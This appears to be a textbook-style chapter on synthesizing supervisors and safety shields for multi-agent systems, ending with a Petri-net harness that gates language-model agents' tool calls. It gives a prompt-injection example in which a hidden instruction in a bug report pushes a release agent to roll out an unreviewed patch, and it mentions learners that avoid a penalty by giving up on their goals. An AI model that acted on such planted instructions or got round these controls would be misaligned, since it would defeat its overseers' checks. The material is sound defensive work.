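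Designers can restore decidability by limiting each supervisor's memory. There are then finitely many possible supervisors, and an algorithm can test every combination. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the memory allowed. A supervisor that has four states, observes three events and can refuse one of them can be built in 4¹² × 2⁴ ways, or about 268 million, which gives about 72 quadrillion pairs. Many of these are the same supervisors with their states renamed, but an exhaustive search is still practical only for very small supervisors. If the search finds no suitable pair, supervisors with more memory may still work.

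### Agents run by different organisations

Suppose the writer belongs to a publisher and the reviewer to an outside company, and each organisation runs its own harness. The undecidability results mean that no tool can determine, for every workflow and division of events, whether suitable supervisors exist. They do not mean that this workflow is unsafe or that nobody can find supervisors for it. The queue has a simple solution, and the organisations can check any proposed finite-state solution before running it.

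They may be able to avoid the difficult problem by agreeing on a protocol first. For the queue, the publisher reports when a draft arrives, the reviewing company reports when it takes one, and each side blocks its own agent's start events when necessary. If those reports are reliable, neither company has to reveal its agent's prompts, reasoning or other tool calls.

The existence theorem also assumes that the same designers choose all the supervisors, using a correct model of the whole plant, and that every supervisor follows the plan. Companies may not be willing to cooperate this closely. One company could change its harness without telling the other, or report that it has taken a draft when it has not. A false report of s2 could make the writer's supervisor allow a second draft while the first is still in the queue. Co-observability does not protect against this unless the designers include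 false reports in the plant model.

A single central harness avoids having to coordinate different views. It can combine the observations of all the local harnesses into a single sequence and refuse any event that one of them could refuse. If it observes every event, the designers can use the ordinary synthesis algorithm. If it misses some events, an algorithm can still decide whether a safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

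Two companies may be unwilling to send all their agents' calls through one harness, and a failure of that harness could stop both agents. They could instead centralise only the shared resource. The server that holds the queue could require the writer to reserve the slot before starting a draft and the reviewer to request a draft before starting a review. It would then observe s1, f1 and s2, and could refuse s1 and s2. That is enough to produce the full six-state behaviour, and the server would not need to observe when a review ended or what either agent did elsewhere.

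## Scaling synthesis to many agents

A central harness that observes every event avoids the undecidable problems of separate supervisors, but engineers must then compute its supervisor from a model of all the agents together. The number of states in that model grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem called *state explosion*. If each agent has three states, such as idle, working and waiting for approval, two agents have 9 joint states and 20 agents have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

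In *Coordination Planning*, Seow, Pham and colleagues used a version of the research tool TCT that could handle up to 2 million states, enough for 13 three-state agents but not for 14. Other software handles far larger models, such as the six-billion-state model of the MRI scanner, by storing sets of states in compressed form. In *Discrete-Event Coordination Design for Distributed Agents*, Pham and Seow recommend two such encodings, binary decision diagrams and state tree structures. Compression works well only if the model is regular enough.

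No method is likely to be fast for every system. Gohari and Wonham (2000) showed in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework* that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely when the plant has m concurrent components or the specification combines n separate rules. In general, an algorithm must construct a state space exponential in m + n. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) proved in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* that deciding whether any supervisor can achieve a global specification for such a plant is PSPACE-complete. These results are consistent with the polynomial bound given earlier for synthesis, because that bound is in terms of the number of states in the combined model, not the number of agents.

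These results describe the worst case. The methods below reduce the computation needed when the system has helpful structure, such as rules that each concern only a few agents, or many agents with the same role.

### One supervisor for each rule

*Modular synthesis* computes a separate supervisor for each rule, using a plant built only from the components whose events the rule mentions. The conjunctive rule then combines the supervisors' decisions. Suppose 20 three-state agents work in ten pairs, and each pair has a two-state rule for its shared file. Each of the ten computations covers at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combined states.

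Komenda and Masopust measured the time saved by computing separate supervisors for a machine with a vertical axis, a horizontal axis and a user interface. Computing four supervisors, one for each requirement, took 5.4 seconds in total, while computing a single supervisor for the whole machine took 4,006 seconds. They checked that the four supervisors together produce the same behaviour as the single one.

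The supervisors must not conflict, as the guards for files A and B did. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether supervisors conflict. For some plants, engineers can avoid the check. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) uses a graph of dependencies to divide a control problem into groups. If the model has certain properties, engineers can solve each group separately, and the combined result is still safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive. Some groups need no synthesis. The method saves nothing if everything falls into one group, which may well happen when all the agents draw on one budget.

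When a single rule spans many agents, engineers can share events between local views until the rule splits into local parts. Finding the smallest set of events to share is NP-hard, but *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2016) points to a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an acceptable set.

### Leaving out detail

*Hierarchical synthesis* takes a detailed plant and a chosen set of important events, and produces a supervisor for a simpler model that contains only those events. For a coding agent, the simpler model might keep *start change*, *change ready* and *merge*, and hide the file reads, edits and test runs in between.

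A task should appear completable in the simpler model only if the real plant can complete it. Suppose an agent sometimes runs out of budget while editing and can never finish, but the simpler model leaves out this event. *Change ready* still appears possible in the model, so the supervisor may let the system enter a dead end. To prevent this, the projection onto the important events must be an observer, as defined earlier, so that histories that look alike in the simpler model can be completed in the same ways. In this example, the designers would have to keep *out of budget* as a visible event.

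*Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control* (Moor, Baier and Wittmann, 2013) calls it well known that such abstractions support nonblocking control, and derives alternative conditions. The observer property also makes the simpler model easier to compute. Pham and Seow note that projecting an automaton takes polynomial time when the property holds, but can take exponential time when it doesn't.

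A model that hides detail can also misrepresent which actions a supervisor can block. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) studies this problem for a software agent in which each high-level action stands for a small program of low-level actions. The paper describes the agent's situation with logical formulas instead of a finite list of states, which suits agents that keep track of many objects.

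To adapt their counterexample, suppose the high-level action *clean migration* is the call *migrate* followed by the result *succeeded*, while *partial migration* is the same call followed by *half applied*. A designer might treat both actions as controllable and permit only the clean one. But the harness can block only the call, so it must permit both actions or neither. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require *local controllability*, meaning that a supervisor can restrict the agent to a set of high-level actions in the simpler model exactly when it can restrict the real agent to some set of low-level versions of those actions.

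They also assume that each low-level run corresponds to only one sequence of high-level actions. Under these conditions, designers can compute the best supervisor for the simpler model and then work out each permitted action separately. The result permits exactly the same detailed runs as a supervisor computed from the full model. In their example, an agent takes a priority shipment from a warehouse to a café. One route passes a place where bad weather or road works may cause a delay, which the specification forbids. The high-level supervisor rules out that route, so the detailed search needs to cover only the roads in the other one.

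The theorem covers one agent and requires each high-level action to finish before the next begins, so it does not apply directly to a team in which one agent's tool calls fall between another's.

### One controller for each agent

Cai and Wonham's *supervisor localization* splits a finished central supervisor into one controller for each agent. Each controller disables only its own agent's events, and together the controllers produce the same behaviour as the central supervisor. A controller can merge states of the central supervisor if the differences between them don't affect its own agent. For the queue, this produces the two supervisors described earlier, each of which needs only two states, *empty* and *full*.

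Localization works for any central supervisor, provided each controller receives reports of the events it needs. This avoids the undecidable search for supervisors that share no information. But engineers must compute the central supervisor first, so localization does not by itself avoid state explosion.

Seow and colleagues arrived at a similar design from research on multi-agent planning. They proved that supervising agents from outside is mathematically equivalent to having the agents coordinate through modules of their own. For two agents, the designers give each agent a copy of the supervisor and remove from it the other agent's events that never change the supervisor's state. The agents then have to tell each other only about the events that remain.

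Their example has two trains that share a single-track tunnel. The first train to arrive must enter first, and the two may never be inside at once. Each train can arrive, enter and leave, but only entering is controllable. The synthesis shows that each train must tell the other when it arrives and when it leaves. It need not tell the other when it enters, because if train 1 arrived first, train 2 has to wait until train 1 leaves, whether or not train 1 has entered.

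Pham and Seow later designed each module separately, so that an agent with few restrictions gets a simpler one. Suitable modules exist exactly when the desired behaviour is controllable and each agent can observe it from its own events plus those the agents communicate. For the queue, the smallest set to communicate is f1 and s2, the same two reports as before. Their exact method for finding the smallest set tries every subset of the events, and 30 events have more than a billion subsets. The smallest set may not produce the fewest messages, because one frequent event can cause more traffic than several rare ones.

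In both designs, the module is part of the agent. For a language-model agent, the module has to run in the harness, because the model may not follow coordination rules that appear only in its prompt.

### Groups of similar agents

Many large teams consist of a few roles with several agents in each. *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2019) uses this structure to compute a supervisor whose size does not depend on the number of agents in each role.

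Suppose ten writers and ten reviewers share the queue with one slot. Liu and colleagues give corresponding events the same name, so that "writer 1 starts" and "writer 7 starts" both become s1. This *relabelling* turns every writer into the same two-state template, and every reviewer into another. The method has four steps:

1. Choose how many agents in each role may work at once. Combine that many agents, relabel their events, and put the roles together to form a small plant.
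2. Relabel the specification in the same way.
3. Compute an ordinary supervisor for the small plant and the relabelled specification.
4. Replace each template event in the supervisor with the corresponding events of all the agents in that role.

The last step adds events but no states. If the designers let one writer and one reviewer work at a time, the result is the earlier six-state supervisor, except that any idle writer may start when the supervisor allows s1.

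The method assumes that each agent is nonblocking on its own, that no two agents share an event, and that different roles have different template events. A useful supervisor must also exist for the system with one agent in each role. The specification must treat agents in the same role alike, so that replacing one writer's event with another's never makes a legal run illegal.

The small plant must also include every uncontrollable event that the full team could produce at the same point. Formally, its language must be controllable with respect to the relabelled language of the full plant. The writers meet this condition because a draft can arrive only after a writer has started, and the supervisor can prevent too many from starting. The condition fails if an agent's first event is uncontrollable, because ten such agents could all start at once, while a small plant built from one agent includes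 only one start.

Checking the condition directly would require the huge model the method is meant to avoid. But Liu and colleagues prove that checking two agents in each role is enough. If the template of one agent is controllable with respect to the relabelled behaviour of two, the condition holds for any number of agents.

The resulting supervisor is safe and nonblocking. It permits at least as much as a supervisor for one agent per role, but may permit less than the best supervisor for the whole team. The table shows the results for the queue. In both relabelled versions, one writer works at a time.

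| Writers and reviewers | Combined states before synthesis | States of the best full supervisor | Relabelled, one reviewer at a time | Relabelled, all reviewers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 32 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 and 5 | 2,048 | 224 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 and 10 | 2,097,152 | 12,288 | 6 | 33 |

Limiting the team to one writer at a time doesn't make the supervisor less permissive, because even the best full supervisor forbids two busy writers, who could deliver two drafts into one slot. Limiting it to one reviewer at a time does make the supervisor less permissive, because a reviewer frees the slot as soon as it takes a draft, and a second reviewer could then take the next one. The supervisor in the last column doesn't have this reviewer limit. It is as permissive as the full one, but it must track how many reviewers are busy, so its size grows in proportion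 to the number of reviewers.

In a factory of this kind, limits equal to the buffer's capacity are enough for full permissiveness for the machines that fill the buffer, but too low for those that empty it, for the reason just given. Liu and colleagues suggest that these limits are enough for both.

Liu and colleagues' larger example is a production line with three roles and two one-slot buffers. Machines in the first role fill the first buffer. Machines in the second role take pieces from it and fill the second buffer. Test units take pieces from the second buffer and either pass them or send them back to the first. Since every role can deliver into a one-slot buffer, even the best full supervisor must restrict how many agents work at once, and the relabelled supervisor is no more restrictive for any number of machines. Liu and colleagues then localize the relabelled supervisor, giving each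 machine in the first role a controller with six states, each machine in the second role one with four, and each test unit one with six. These controllers stay the same size however large the team is, and nobody has to recompute them when a machine joins or leaves.

Other methods exploit similarity among agents without such strict assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that lets similar agents share events, but the size of its models still depends on the number of agents and can grow exponentially with it.

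### Similar agents with hidden events

In 2022 Liu, Komenda and Li extended the relabelling method to supervisors that cannot observe every event. The supervisor remains safe, but it is guaranteed to be maximally permissive only under further conditions. The main one, *relabelling observation consistency*, requires that whenever a template history fits the relabelled observations, some real run matches both that history and the original observations, including which agent did what.

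A team of two coding agents can violate this. Suppose each agent loads its credentials, which the harness does not observe, and then makes up to two edits, which the harness does observe. The harness sees an edit by agent 1 and then an edit by agent 2. Once the agents' names are merged, a run with one credential load followed by two edits fits these observations. No real run has only one load, because both agents made edits and so both must have loaded their credentials. The supervisor may therefore refuse a call because of a run that could not have occurred.

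The 2022 paper stated that the condition always holds when agents in the same role share no events. *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) disproved this with two machines that behave like these coding agents. The error affects only the guarantee of maximal permissiveness. A supervisor for a team that violates the condition is still safe and may still be maximally permissive.

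Masopust also proved that the condition is decidable, but that checking it is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time test exists for deterministic plants in which the relabelling never merges two hidden events. This rarely helps a team of identical agents, because the relabelling merges their hidden events if each agent has its own. Another test succeeds when agents are fully interchangeable, meaning that wherever one agent's observable event can occur, so can the corresponding event of any other agent in the role. The coding agents fail this test because an agent that has not loaded its credentials cannot make an edit.

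Designers can check each role separately to confirm that the supervisor is maximally permissive if the roles share neither events nor template names. But the check for each role still has to combine all the agents in that role, so the computation can grow exponentially with their number, even though the supervisor's size does not depend on the size of the team.

Another condition, local observation consistency, compares the hidden events that can follow histories that look alike. In *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), Masopust proved that checking it takes polynomial time for deterministic plants and is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic ones.

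The counterpart of observation consistency in hierarchical control is one of the conditions that Miao and colleagues proved undecidable. Masopust explains that observation consistency is decidable under relabelling because relabelling renames events but never erases them. Each pair of a template history and a matching observation can then be written as a single string, so the condition can be checked by comparing two finite automata.

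### Language-model agents that are alike on paper

Two agents with the same job description can share a template if the harness accepts the same calls in the same order from both. The agents may behave very differently, especially if they run on different models, but a template lists the sequences of events an agent could produce, regardless of which it will choose. The same template can therefore describe a careful agent and a careless one.

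The template fails when an agent can do something that the template leaves out. Suppose one writer can also start background jobs with a command-line tool. The completion of each job is an uncontrollable event that the small plant does not contain, so the guarantee no longer holds. Designers should therefore define roles by the tools and permissions that the harness grants, and put agents with different tools in different roles.

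Rules about individual agents, such as the rule that only the agent that requested an approval may use it, need a different method. After relabelling, a run in which agent 2 uses agent 1's approval looks the same as one in which agent 1 uses it, so a relabelled supervisor cannot enforce the rule. With modular synthesis, the designers can compute one small supervisor for the rule, give each agent a copy, and use the relabelled supervisor only for the shared queue. They must still check that the supervisors do not conflict.

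The number of agents may also change during a run, for example when an orchestrator creates helpers for a large job. With most of these methods, the designers would have to change the plant model and recompute the supervisor. But a relabelled supervisor already covers any new agent that has the right template and starts idle. If the supervisor depends on how many agents are busy, the harness can keep that number in a counter, much as a Petri net does with tokens.

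An agent that disappears during a task causes more trouble. If a writer crashes while drafting, f1 never occurs, so the supervisor still counts that writer as busy and no other writer may start. To prevent this, the designers can add to the template an uncontrollable event, *writer lost*, that returns the writer to idle without adding a draft to the queue. The harness must revoke the lost writer's access to the queue before it reports this event. Otherwise, a writer that was only slow could deliver its draft after another writer has filled the slot.

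## Shields around agents that learn by trial and error

A supervisor does not depend on what an agent will choose, so the same approach can constrain agents whose behaviour nobody programmed directly. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to pick its next action. Unconstrained, it may crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. A *shield*, computed from a model of the agent's surroundings and a specification, blocks the learner's unsafe actions during and after training.

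*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) traces shielding to Bloem and colleagues, who developed shield synthesis in 2015 to enforce safety properties on running systems, and to Alshiekh and colleagues, who adapted it in 2018 for a single learning agent.

### The winning region of a safety game

Shield synthesis treats safety as a game between the agents and their environment. In each round, the agents observe the situation and choose a joint action, one action for each agent. They lose if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. As in supervisor synthesis, an algorithm finds this region by repeatedly deleting states. Here it deletes any state in which every available joint action could lead outside the remaining set.

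Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at two squares per step and can change its speed by at most one each step. With two free squares ahead, it could keep its speed for another step without hitting anything. But it would then be next to the wall at speed two, and even if it braked, it would move one more square and hit the wall. That state is outside the winning region, so the shield makes the robot brake a step earlier.

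*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) describes two ways a shield can intervene, called pre-shielding and post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses from a list of only safe actions. In post-shielding, the agent may propose any action, and the shield replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action. For example, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe two agents in neighbouring squares of a corridor. If one stays put and the other tries to move into its square, the shield makes both stay and gives the second agent a small penalty, from which it can learn to stop proposing the move.

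### Shields, supervisors and reactive synthesis

Shields come from *reactive synthesis*, a branch of computer science that goes back to a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957: construct a program that meets a specification for every possible sequence of inputs. Reactive synthesis and supervisory control theory developed largely separately, the first among computer scientists and the second among control engineers. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) connected them by translating the basic supervisory control problem, with full observation and one nonblocking supervisor, into reactive synthesis. The translation adds a plant and a requirement of maximal permissiveness to the classical synthesis problem.

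In the classical problem, the environment may supply any input at any time. Designers who expect better behaviour write it into the specification as an assumption, and the program must meet its requirement only if that assumption holds. A program can sometimes satisfy such a rule by making the assumption false. For example, if the rule is that every draft gets reviewed as long as the reviewer keeps collecting drafts, a program can satisfy it by locking the reviewer out of the queue. In supervisory control, the plant model describes what the reviewer can do, and the nonblocking requirement rules out a supervisor that lets a draft into the queue and then leaves it stuck there.

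Reactive synthesis can require that every run eventually deploys the software, while nonblocking requires only that deployment always remains possible. This difference determines whether a most permissive solution exists. One controller might deploy immediately, another after one step of waiting, another after two, and so on. A controller that permitted all these runs would have to permit waiting at every step, so it would also permit a run that never deploys. The nonblocking requirement allows that endless run, which is why combining nonblocking supervisors produces another nonblocking supervisor. Reactive synthesis usually looks for any program that works, since the program chooses every output.

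A shield leaves the choice of action to a learner, so permissiveness matters again. Most shields enforce only safety, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) notes that in this case the union of all correct shields is the unique most permissive one. But such a shield does not have to be nonblocking. It must leave the agents at least one action in every state, and waiting forever may satisfy that. The reward therefore has to lead the agents to finish.

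### A central shield and regional shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first placed a single shield around two agents that had to cross each of four grid maps without colliding. When a joint action was unsafe, the shield changed as few of the agents' actions as possible. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes with CQ-learning, in which each agent considers the other only where they might conflict. The table gives the results after training, averaged over ten runs.

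| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The agents had no collisions with either kind of shield. The central shield also raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because removing unsafe actions made learning more stable. In tests with a simpler learning method, increasing the collision penalty instead of using a shield did not reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on reaching their targets.

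The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, so they divided each map into blocks of three by three squares and gave each block its own shield. They called this *factored shielding*. An agent can cross a border only if the shield of the block it is leaving and the shield of the block it is entering both allow it. Otherwise it stays put. In two navigation tasks with four agents, factored shielding eliminated all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, though the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task. Every shield took less than two minutes to compute.

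The borders cause delays. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan's *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck there because neighbouring shields don't share information, so a shield may reject a safe move. Their method instead merges the shields of nearby agents as needed. But Brorholt and colleagues point out that these merged shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

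### Shields that need no communication

A central shield has to see every agent's proposed action before any of them acts. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) remove this requirement by splitting a central shield into one for each agent. They start from a central shield, rather than searching for separate shields directly, because related problems are undecidable. Every combination of actions that the individual shields permit must be safe, and each agent must be able to work out the shield's next state from its own observations.

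For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries adding actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if both conditions still hold. The result depends on the order in which it tries the actions. When two agents compete for a square, one of them in effect gets right of way.

On the same four maps, again with two agents, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields permitted 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Agents with either kind of shield committed no violations in testing, while unshielded agents committed up to 12.3 per 100 episodes. Melcer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of shield perform comparably. The results broadly support this, except that on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, agents with separate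 shields scored 80.3 on average, compared with 88.4 for those with the central one, a gap of more than twice the standard error.

In the second test, two particles had momentum, so an agent had to slow down well in advance to avoid a collision. In one version, the agents could observe each other's relative position but not speed. The table gives average rewards, with violations per 100 test episodes in brackets.

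| Agents observe | Starting positions | Central shield | Separate shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Fixed | 70.9 (0) | 82.8 (0) | 67.8 (34.3) |
| Position only | Random | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |
| Position and speed | Fixed | 91.6 (0) | 91.6 (0) | 90.7 (3.0) |
| Position and speed | Random | 94.6 (0) | 94.6 (0) | 93.7 (2.8) |

The shields helped most when the agents could not observe the particles' speed. A shield has memory, so it can infer speed from successive positions, while the learned policies reacted only to the current observation.

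This method still requires all the agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, published by the same researchers in 2024, extends it to agents with different observations. Splitting a shield also doesn't reduce the computation needed to build the central one. The central shield for the particles had 170,348 states before simplification, with only two agents.

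### Agents that rely on each other's shields

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield instead of using a central one. Their main example is a line of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents, in which each car must stay less than 200 metres behind the one in front without hitting it. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might crash into it and bring it to a halt. They therefore compute the shields in order from the back. The last car's shield needs no assumption because there is no car behind it. Each of the other shields may assume that the shield of the car behind prevents a collision. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, and the fixed order ensures that no guarantee depends on itself.

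With only three cars, computing a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the researchers reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full rule, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all the other agents could reuse it.

The researchers then trained the agents one at a time and observed no violations. The penalty, based on the distances between cars, fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best unshielded policy, trained with MAPPO, a standard method, reached 16,854, but it did so by driving very close to the car in front, and it sometimes crashed. In a second test, with ten connected chemical tanks, the shields took less than a second to compute. The shielded agents reached a penalty of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded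 policy. The researchers wrote the guarantees by hand in both tests, and they call finding them "an art".

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) automates part of that search and allows agents to rely on each other in a circle. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. If agent 2 commits to 0, agent 1 may choose freely, and vice versa. Each of these two arrangements permits a combination the other forbids, and giving both agents free choice would permit (1, 1), so, as with decentralised supervisors, there is no single best solution.

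In this method, a *contract* assigns one such commitment to each agent. Before training, software enumerates candidate contracts and keeps a contract only if its commitments together imply the global safety rule and its masks can enforce them. The software checks all the commitments at once, so circular dependence among them is not a problem. During training, another algorithm tries the remaining contracts and favours those that bring the most reward, switching only between episodes. A strict contract may bring more reward than a maximally permissive one, because ruling out more actions can make it easier for agents to learn to coordinate.

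One of the six test worlds has two doors that stay open only while helpers stand on pressure plates. A third agent must pass through both doors to reach a goal, and until then it must always have a way back. An ordinary shield has to allow for a helper stepping off at any moment, so the comparison version keeps the third agent away from the doors, which is safe but prevents it from reaching the goal. Under the contract, the helpers' own shields keep them on the plates, so the third agent can go through.

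These tests used only two or three agents. In three of the six worlds, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and approached the reward of a shielded learner that controlled all the agents centrally. Adalat and colleagues report the rewards as learning curves from three runs each. Training with contracts took 0.50 to 1.04 hours, about the same as with ordinary shields, but this excludes the time to build the library of contracts. For a line of three cars, the search examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22.

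### Bounding risk instead of excluding it

The shields above depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If a robot could slip into lava from any adjacent square, such a shield bans all those squares, however rare slipping is. If every route carries some risk, the winning region may be empty.

A *probabilistic shield* computes the probability that each action will lead to a violation, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world with lava. The shield kept the agent away from the lava, at a distance that depended on whether the threshold was 0.01 or 0.001. In a second world, where an adversary chased the agent, the shield used a threshold of zero and calculated risk based on the worst moves the adversary could make. The agent learned to reach its goal quickly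 and consistently avoided capture.

A threshold on each action does not cap the risk of a whole run. Suppose every step along the lava carries a 1% chance of falling in, and the robot could walk away safely after any step. Each step passes a 1% threshold, but a robot that takes 100 of them has a 63% chance of falling in. Even at 0.1% per step, the total is almost 10%. To limit the total risk, designers have to track how much the agent has already taken, or choose a threshold that allows for the length of the run.

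### When the model is learned or wrong

A shield that excludes all risk doesn't need exact probabilities, but its model must include every outcome that matters to safety. As with uncontrollable events, including extra outcomes only makes the shield stricter, but omitting one can make it unsafe. Such omissions are easy to make even when modeling a toy world. Melcer and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

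A probabilistic shield also needs the probabilities, which designers seldom know. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield for a whole set of possible probabilities. They prove that it admits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set. Existing statistical methods can estimate such a set from samples, with a chosen level of confidence that it contains the true values, but the safety guarantee then holds only with that confidence.

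Low thresholds require a lot of data. If an action has caused no accident in 1,000 independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% would have to block the action until it had gone about 3,000 trials without an accident. Somebody has to run those trials in a simulator or another setting where accidents are tolerable.

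Estimated probabilities that include another agent's behaviour go out of date as that agent learns and its policy changes. The multi-agent shields described above avoid this problem because they allow for every action that the other agents' shields permit. Their guarantees therefore hold however the policies change during training, provided that every agent keeps its shield. If one car in the line drove without a shield, the car ahead would lose its safety guarantee, which assumes that the car behind takes only permitted actions.

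Melcer, Amato and Tripakis go further in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their shield is for cooperating agents that observe everything, and it has to learn from experience what counts as unsafe because nobody supplies a model or a safety rule.

The four multi-agent studies that computed shields from a given model found no violations. The theorems predict this when the model is correct, and the agents ran in simulators that matched the model. The result confirms that the researchers implemented their shields correctly, but it can't show how often a model of a real workplace would omit something important. We learn more from the experiments about reward, which usually fell only a little, and about computing time, which separate shields can cut from hours to seconds.

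The environments were also small. The largest had ten agents, each with at most nine possible actions, and a few positions, speeds or tank levels were enough to define which states were unsafe. In a more complex environment, an agent might find an action that the shield's model wrongly treats as safe. If that action brought more reward, training would teach the agent to repeat it.

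## A synthesized supervisor between language-model agents and their tools

Language-model agents work in far more complex surroundings than a grid of squares, but a harness needs to model only the facts that decide whether a tool call may go ahead now, such as whether the tests have run, whether a person has approved the patch, and whether the agent has already used that approval. Gu and Zhu build their execution harness around a Petri net that models these facts, and they compute the harness's supervisor by the classical method. A Petri net can count things like approvals more easily than an automaton can.

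### Petri nets

A *Petri net* describes each event by what it needs and what it produces. It has *places*, which hold marks, and *transitions*, which represent events. A transition is *enabled* when all the marks it needs are present. When it *fires*, it removes those marks and adds the ones it produces, in a single step. The distribution of marks over the places, called the *marking*, is the state of the net. Most textbooks call the marks "tokens", a term avoided here because language models also process tokens of text. The marks are unrelated to the marked states of an automaton, which Gu and Zhu call terminal.

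In a net for the writer and reviewer, the event s1 would move a mark from the place *writer idle* to *writer busy*. The event f1 would move it back and add a mark to *draft waiting*. Ten writers would need ten marks in *writer idle* but no extra places, so the net would stay small, although the number of states it can reach would still grow.

Gu and Zhu's version is the *agentic execution Petri net*. It labels each transition with an action (such as the name of a tool), the agent, person or outside system responsible for it, and whether the harness can refuse it. A mark can also carry data, such as the digital fingerprint of an approved file. If the data can take only finitely many values, software can expand the net into an ordinary one with a separate place for each value.

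### One call through four checks

The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can map the text to a controllable transition that belongs to this agent.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example because the recipient of an email is on an approved list.
3. The current state enables the transition.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

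Suppose a hidden instruction in a bug report causes the release agent to try to start a rollout before anyone has reviewed the patch. The interface recognises the call, and its arguments pass validation. But the call fails the third check because the transition needs an approval mark, which is missing. This check depends only on the transition and the state, so the wording of the request makes no difference.

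The fourth check stops calls that are possible but dangerous. Suppose the reviewer has approved the release and the rollout has put it on a staging server, but an incident has since frozen all releases. The net enables *publish*, because there is a release to publish. The supervisor blocks it, because publishing would lead to a forbidden state.

When a call passes, the harness executes it and fires the transition. The harness then records the result in the net as an uncontrollable transition and gives it to the model as untrusted text. If the harness observes an event that is impossible according to the net, it stops admitting calls and alerts a person, since its record of the state may be wrong.

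The proofs cover the last two checks but establish little about the first two. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the most error-prone part, and they do not analyse the validator. If the validator misses a backdoor in a patch carried by a permitted call, the harness executes the call.

Recognising a call can also be difficult, because an agent can write the same action in several ways. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 324 pairs of equivalent calls to 27 high-risk tools. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs that the software failed to recognise as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the software never treated two calls with different effects as the same.

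### Approvals that are used up

A transition can either *test* a mark, which leaves it in place, or *consume* it, which removes it. If deployments only test a simple "approved" flag, an agent can rely on one approval for any number of them. In Gu and Zhu's net, a deployment consumes its approval, so the next deployment needs a new one.

This guarantees that executions never exceed approvals. Suppose that only *approve* adds marks to the approval place, one at a time, and only *execute* removes them, also one at a time. Let m₀ be the number of marks at the start, A the number of approvals so far and E the number of executions. The number of marks now is

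m = m₀ + A − E.

An execution can fire only if there is a mark to remove, so m is never negative. Therefore

E ≤ m₀ + A,

and if there are no marks at the start, E ≤ A. The argument requires no search through states and holds for any number of approvals. No finite automaton can enforce the same rule without an upper limit on unused approvals, because it would need a separate state for each possible number of them.

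The inequality holds for each file separately if each mark includes the approved file's fingerprint and the harness computes the fingerprint of the file it actually deploys.

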